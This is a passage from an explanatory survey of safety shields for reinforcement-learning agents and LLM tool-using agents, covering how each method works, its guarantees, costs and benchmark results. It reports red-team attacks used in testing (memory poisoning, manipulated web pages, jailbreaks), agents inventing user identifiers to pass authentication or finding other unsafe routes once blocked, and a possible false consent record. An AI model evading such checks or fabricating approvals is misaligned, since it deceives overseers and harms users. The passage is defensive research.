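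The method assumes that someone supplies the options and that each ends within a fixed number of steps, N. Given this limit, Ascari and colleagues prove that the formula has exactly one solution and that repeated exact updates reach it in at most N rounds. They also assume that the safety of each step is independent of the others, given the states and actions. This can be wrong if one uncertain fact affects the whole option. For example, if a road has a 10 per cent chance of being icy throughout, multiplying a safety of 0.9 over ten steps gives 0.35, but the option's true safety could be 0.9.

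They tested the method in a simulated city, with correct rules and noise-free sensors, and averaged the results over ten seeds. On the larger map, the agent had to take a long detour around a military zone and, during school hours, around pedestrians. With a critic that learned alongside the policy, the shielded agent had 87 per cent fewer violations than an unshielded agent that used the same options, and 83 per cent fewer than an agent with a constraint on expected cost. With a critic trained beforehand, the shielded agent had almost no violations, though collecting the data to train such a critic may itself cause some.

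With the one-step shield, the agent also committed few violations on this map, but it never learned to reach the goal. The smaller map gives a fairer comparison because agents with either shield solved it. On that map, the agent repeated its previous action 30 per cent of the time, so it had to turn away from pedestrians early. Agents with the option shield committed 75 per cent fewer violations than those with the one-step shield when the option shield's critic learned during training, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic was trained beforehand.

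If the critic is exact, the earlier proof still applies, and the agent's choice of option is at least as safe as without the shield. A learned critic's error has no proven limit, so the agents in these experiments had no such guarantee. The formula also ignores everything after the option ends, so a perfectly safe drive to the next junction can still lead into a dead end.

### Using the shield only where the policy needs it

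In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Corsi, Amir and colleagues run the shield less often. They trained more than 250 agents to steer around obstacles in a simple two-dimensional world and examined the five best. None of the five crashed in 100 trials, but for each one a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, found inputs that would make it act unsafely.

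Their method divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses random tests to sort them into apparently safe and unsafe ones. The verifier tries to prove that the policy is safe on every input in each apparently safe box, and the method reclassifies any box where the proof fails as unsafe. This left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, too many to search quickly at every step, so the method merges them into fewer, larger regions. The agent runs the shield only when its input falls in one of these regions. The regions may include some safe inputs, which makes the shield run more often than necessary but does not weaken the guarantee. Rewriting the regions as a compact logical formula made the lookup slightly slower, so the timed tests left out that step.

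Episodes took 31 to 40 times as long with the shield always on as they did without it. The new method ran the shield in 29 to 45 per cent of steps and reduced this to 13 to 22 times as long. Verifying each policy took about two hours on a computing cluster, while synthesising the shield took less than three seconds.

In a second task, a robot had to navigate an unknown space using only its own sensors. Three of the five policies needed the shield in less than 4 per cent of steps, which reduced the slowdown from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 1.8 times. But Corsi and colleagues skipped the verifier in this task to save time, so the evidence that the other regions are safe comes from random tests and is only probabilistic.

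With full verification, the agent has the same guarantee as if the shield ran at every step. The proof covers only one network, so further training invalidates it. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than one that is still learning.

### Sampling a learned model of the world

In approximate model-based shielding, the agent learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The method therefore does not need a handwritten model or a logic program that describes future steps. Before each action, the shield uses the world model to simulate many possible futures under the current policy. If too many contain a violation, the shield switches to a backup policy that the agent has trained to avoid violations.

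In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) used 512 simulated futures per decision and aimed for at least a 90 per cent chance of staying safe for 30 steps. They allowed for a sampling error of 9 percentage points, so the shield accepted the policy's action only if at least 99 per cent of the futures were safe, with at most five violations among the 512. The model simulated only 15 steps because its errors build up over longer simulations. Two other networks estimated the later risk.

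They trained two agents on each of two games, one with the shield and one without. In *Assault*, a shooting game, violations during training fell from 11,726 to 8,579 with the shield, and the best score rose from 34,753 to 57,504. In *Seaquest*, violations fell from 15,697 to 4,889, but the best score also fell, from 11,400 to 7,040. They ran each setting only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

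In 2024, *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* applied the method to three simulated robot tasks from Safety Gym. At first, the main policy kept proposing a direct route through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so the researchers added penalties to make the main policy learn about safety too. In the simplest task, the three versions with penalties averaged 9,354 to 13,937 violations in a million frames, compared with 24,996 for an agent with the same kind of world model and a constraint on expected cost. Their returns were slightly lower, at 17.3 to 18.2 compared with 19.2. On a harder version of the task, violations fell from about 52,000 to 30,000, and returns fell from 15.8 to around 10.

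The 2024 paper also proves how accurate the world model has to be. To estimate the probability of staying safe for n steps within ε, it is enough that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, satisfies

D(real transitions, predicted transitions) ≤ ε² / (2n²)

in every state, and that the shield draws at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) samples. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the model's probability for any event at the next step may be wrong by at most 0.15 percentage points. Over 30 steps, such errors add up to at most 4.5 points, which leaves the other 4.5 for sampling error. Doubling the look-ahead reduces the permitted divergence to a quarter.

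If the model is accurate enough, each check gives a correct answer with high probability. The paper describes this accuracy as a strong assumption, which may hold only after the agent has explored the whole environment. If the agent has never encountered a hazard, its model may predict safe futures there, and drawing more samples from the same model does not correct the error. When a check fails, the agent's safety depends on the backup policy, which may also be unreliable early in training.

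## Logical shields for language-model agents

The policies in the earlier sections chose from a short list of moves or output a few numbers, such as a steering angle. A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind a chatbot, connected to tools such as a company database or a web browser. The model instead acts by writing a tool call, text that names a function and its arguments, such as "refund order 52 to this bank card". Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.

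Nobody can list every tool call a language-model agent might write, and a coding agent's action can be a whole program, so a shield cannot mask unsafe actions in advance. It has to be a post-shield, which checks each call before the software runs it. The shield also has no MDP to plan with, because nobody knows the probabilities of what a customer will type or what a website will return. The rules usually exist only as prose in handbooks and regulations, so a person or another language model has to translate them into logic.

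### Turning a handbook into rules

Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *SHIELDAGENT*, built a shield for agents that use websites. ShieldAgent is itself an LLM agent. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to read documents such as the EU's AI Act or the handbook of the software company GitLab. For each requirement, GPT-4o records what the terms mean, when it applies, what it restricts and where it appears in the document. It then rewrites the requirement in LTL using predicates, which are statements that are true or false in a given situation. One of GitLab's requirements becomes

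(confidential data ∧ ¬authorised user) → ¬delete data,

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then".

The first translations can be vague or repetitive, so GPT-4o revises them several times. It rewrites predicates that the shield can't observe directly, splits compound rules, and merges rules that mean the same thing. Human experts can then correct the result.

ShieldAgent groups predicates that occur in the same rule or have similar meanings, so that it doesn't have to check every rule for every action. It builds a circuit for each action from the groups of rules that involve that action. For example, when the agent tries to delete data, the shield can skip the rules about buying products.

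### Deciding whether an action is safe

Suppose the agent proposes to delete a file. ShieldAgent retrieves the circuit for deletion and must check whether the file is confidential and whether the user is authorised. It writes a plan for these checks, using stored plans that worked before as examples. The plan can include searching the history of the run, asking a model yes-or-no questions and sending content to a moderation service. ShieldAgent uses the results to mark every predicate true or false.

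Each rule has a weight, which training sets using runs labelled safe or unsafe. The probability of a possible world is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. ShieldAgent compares two worlds that differ only in whether the agent acts, and allows the action if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε.

Suppose the file is confidential, the user is not authorised, and the only rule is the deletion rule, with weight 2. The world where the agent deletes the file breaks the rule and gets e⁰ = 1, while the other world gets e² = 7.4. Their probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88, a difference of −0.76, so the shield blocks the deletion if ε is zero. If the user is authorised, both worlds satisfy the rule and the difference is zero. With a positive ε, the shield would block this harmless deletion too, unless some other rule favoured it.

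A heavier rule can override a lighter one. If a second rule with weight 3 requires deletion whenever a customer asks for it, deleting scores e³ = 20.1 against 7.4 for not deleting, and the shield allows it even though it breaks the first rule. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating them all as absolute would cause many false alarms. But the weights also mean that ShieldAgent can allow an action it has correctly identified as a violation.

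The calculation is easy because ShieldAgent rounds every fact to true or false. This leaves only two worlds to compare, instead of the enormous number that makes weighted model counting hard.

### How well ShieldAgent works

The test set contains 3,110 recorded runs of a web agent on six websites, half of them safe. To produce the unsafe runs, Chen and colleagues attacked the agent by planting misleading examples in its memory or manipulating the web pages it visited. They compared ShieldAgent with a single GPT-4o prompt containing all the rules, with GPT-4o checking one rule after another, and with GuardAgent, an earlier LLM-based guard. The table averages the results for the two attacks.

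| Method | Accuracy | Safe runs flagged | Broken rules identified | GPT-4o calls | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 74.6% | 7.1% | 31.5% | 1 | 6.5 s |
| Rule by rule | 81.8% | 16.6% | 72.0% | 29.3 | 77.7 s |
| GuardAgent | 83.1% | 12.5% | 63.0% | 14.2 | 60.5 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91.1% | 4.8% | 90.1% | 10.4 | 32.5 s |

The paper reports that ShieldAgent makes 64.7 per cent fewer model calls and takes 58.2 per cent less time than checking rule by rule. It still takes five times as long as a single prompt. The count of model calls also leaves out those to two small models that the researchers trained to search the history and answer yes-or-no questions.

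If safe and unsafe runs count equally towards accuracy, ShieldAgent missed about 13 per cent of the unsafe ones. In a separate test, it checked a live agent at each step and gave the agent feedback. The share of completed tasks that complied with the rules rose from 23 to 51 per cent on GitLab and from 68 to 81 per cent on a map website. ShieldAgent did better than any of the other methods.

### Rules that run as ordinary code

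*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a much simpler rule language. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. The conditions are short Python functions, and the rule applies if all of them return true. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the system asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model reconsider.

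Evaluating the conditions took 2.8 milliseconds for a coding agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds on average, and 1.1 milliseconds for a simulated household robot, whose runs lasted 9.8 seconds. With handwritten rules, the robot completed none of the hazardous tasks in the test, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

The errors came from the rules. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87 per cent of risky code and 71 per cent of hazardous household tasks. One rule banned all pouring, even watering a plant, while another allowed a kettle full of wine to be put on a hot stove. Some rules for code protected only the files named in o1's examples.

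An independent test gave much worse results. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, gave a household agent hazardous instructions disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. AgentSpec failed to intervene in 80 per cent of these cases, and the share that ended in harm fell only from 48 to 36 per cent. Both tests used tasks from the same collection, but the rules in the original test were based on the collection's descriptions of the risks, so the independent test may have used less suitable rules. AgentSpec wrongly stopped only 3.4 per cent of safe tasks.

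### A solver for rules about order

Some rules concern the order of events. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present Agent-C, whose rule language includes operators such as "Before" and "After". Under one rule, the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer by email, and only if the order belongs to that customer.

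When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to a log of the run and translates the log and rules into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists". It then uses Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to check whether any continuation of the log would satisfy all the rules. If so, the call can run. If not, or if Z3 has no answer within two minutes, the model must write another call.

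This check is more lenient than a safety game, in which the environment picks the worst continuation, because Z3 only has to find one continuation that satisfies the rules. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, Agent-C lets the agent open a file because it could close that file later. If the model then ends the conversation with the file still open, Agent-C records an error but doesn't make the model close the file.

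In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, every run with Agent-C obeyed the formal rules. With Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, Agent-C raised the share of shop runs that obeyed the rules from 38 to 100 per cent, and the share that also completed the task from 26 to 53 per cent. With AgentSpec, using rules that Kamath and colleagues wrote for it, the corresponding shares were 84 and 37 per cent. In the airline runs with the same model, though, AgentSpec completed slightly more tasks within the rules than Agent-C (39 against 36 per cent).

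Across both settings, the average Qwen3-32B task took 333 seconds without a shield, 409 with AgentSpec and 480 with Agent-C. AgentSpec's checks need only milliseconds, so much of the extra time probably comes from the model writing more text after a rejected call. The paper does not report how much of the time Z3 took.

### Predicting violations from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025; earlier called Pro2Guard) estimates which states a run is likely to reach; AgentSpec and Agent-C don't. It uses a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without choices of action. The designer picks a few predicates, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of truth values becomes a state. ProbGuard estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting transitions in recorded runs. In one example, 184 transitions began with the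 stove off and the agent in the kitchen. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimated probability was 17 per cent.

The safety rule is a formula in a temporal logic related to LTL and usually requires that the agent never reach an unsafe state. At each step, a program called a model checker calculates the probability that the run will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The calculation took 430 milliseconds per decision, but storing the results for each state in advance cut the time to between 5 and 50 milliseconds. Adding predicates can make the calculation slow again, because each one can double the number of states.

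Without monitoring, a household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6 per cent of runs and completed 59.4 per cent of tasks. Stopping it whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6 per cent, but also reduced completed tasks to 10.4 per cent. When the agent was warned instead, it behaved unsafely in 14.1 per cent of runs and completed 47.7 per cent of tasks. On a driving system that doesn't use an LLM, ProbGuard warned of every violation tested in advance. It raised no false alarms at a threshold of 0.3, but flagged 75 per cent of safe scenarios at 0.5 and all of them at 0.7.

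The probabilities describe what the agent usually does, not the lowest risk it could still achieve, so they may be wrong for a new version of the model. ProbGuard learned each chain from only 30 runs. It calculates that a formal guarantee on a chain's accuracy would require at least 185 runs, and a stronger one between 530 and about 100,000 for the household agent. Even then, the guarantee would not cover errors from leaving out an important predicate.

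### Where the time goes

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) combines fixed checks with an LLM judge and measures the time each adds. The fixed checks run first, on the record of where an agent's data came from, and add less than 10 milliseconds per run. Only unclear cases go to the judge, which takes 1.2 seconds per call. Using the judge for every action would add 2.4 seconds per run, but only 3.1 per cent of actions need it, so it adds 0.073 seconds on average.

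The independent household test also included RoboGuard, which uses an LLM to turn general rules into temporal logic for each scene, and RoboSafe, which uses an LLM to reason about every action. The table compares how long each system's checks take.

| System | What the check involves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Python conditions | 1–3 ms per check |
| Agent-Sentry | Fixed checks only | under 10 ms per run |
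| ProbGuard | Stored probabilities | 5–50 ms per decision |
| ProbGuard | Model checker | 430 ms per decision |
| RoboGuard | LLM translates the rules | 7.6 s per run |
| RoboSafe | LLM reasons about each action | 22.8 s per run |
| ShieldAgent | About ten GPT-4o calls | 32.5 s per run |

In most of these systems, model calls that translate rules or extract facts take much longer than evaluating the logic. The four-step Pacman shield, by contrast, was slow because of its logic. Evaluating the logic is faster in the agent systems because most of them treat the facts as certain and look at what has already happened instead of many possible futures. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language in which checking a fixed set of rules takes time polynomial in the number of recorded facts.

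*SARC* (2026) argues against using an LLM for run-time checks, because the check would be as unpredictable as the agent it is meant to control. Simple code can miss dangers that depend on meaning or context, though. In the household test, RoboSafe missed only 7 per cent of the attacks that AgentSpec mostly missed. But it also blocked 91 per cent of safe instructions, which made the agent practically useless.

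### Blocking a call can help the agent

A language model can read a rule in its instructions and still break it, especially if a user pushes it to. Kamath and colleagues wrote 17 shop scenarios in which a user tries to get the agent to do something forbidden, such as cancelling another person's order. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, carried out the harmful request in 29 per cent of runs without a shield and in none with the Agent-C shield. The shield's solver takes only the log as input, so a prompt that may persuade the model has no effect on the solver.

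Agent-C also raised the share of ordinary shop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed within the rules from 76.5 to 80.5 per cent. Some of this gain may come from the test counting a completed task that breaks a rule as a failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) avoids this problem by judging success from the final state of the data. It found that blocking forbidden calls can increase task success, because some of them would have corrupted the data and made the task impossible to finish.

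### What a passed check proves

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log obeys the rules, it will still obey them after any call that Agent-C approves. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the database during a run, and it covers the formal rules, not the handbook. It also does not show that the log is accurate. A rule about refunds can rely on a database lookup for the original payment method, but for rules that require the customer's consent, the agent records the approval by calling a special tool. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the log contains a false approval and the proof still holds.

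Agents do exploit such gaps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, or found another unsafe route after the shield blocked the first.

Errors can also arise when a model translates a written policy into formal rules. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes checking code together with a machine-checked proof that the code matches a formal specification. But the model also writes the specification from the handbook, and the proof does not cover that step. *NOMOS* (2026) found structural defects in 37 per cent of the rules that a model extracted from an airline's policies and in 13 per cent of those for a shop. Some rules referred to an argument that the tool did not have and would have blocked the tool permanently. An automatic test can find such mistakes in milliseconds, but a well-formed rule can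 still mean something different from the original text.

Most of these systems also check only the next call, so an agent can obey every rule and still reach a point where it cannot finish the task safely. To avoid this, *Soteria* (2026) has the model write a complete plan first. The Dafny verifier must then prove that every possible run of the plan obeys the rules and cannot get stuck. The proof relies on a contract for each tool, which states what must be true before a call and what will be true after it. These contracts serve the same purpose as the conservative abstraction in a safety game, so the proof no longer applies if a tool does something its contract rules out.
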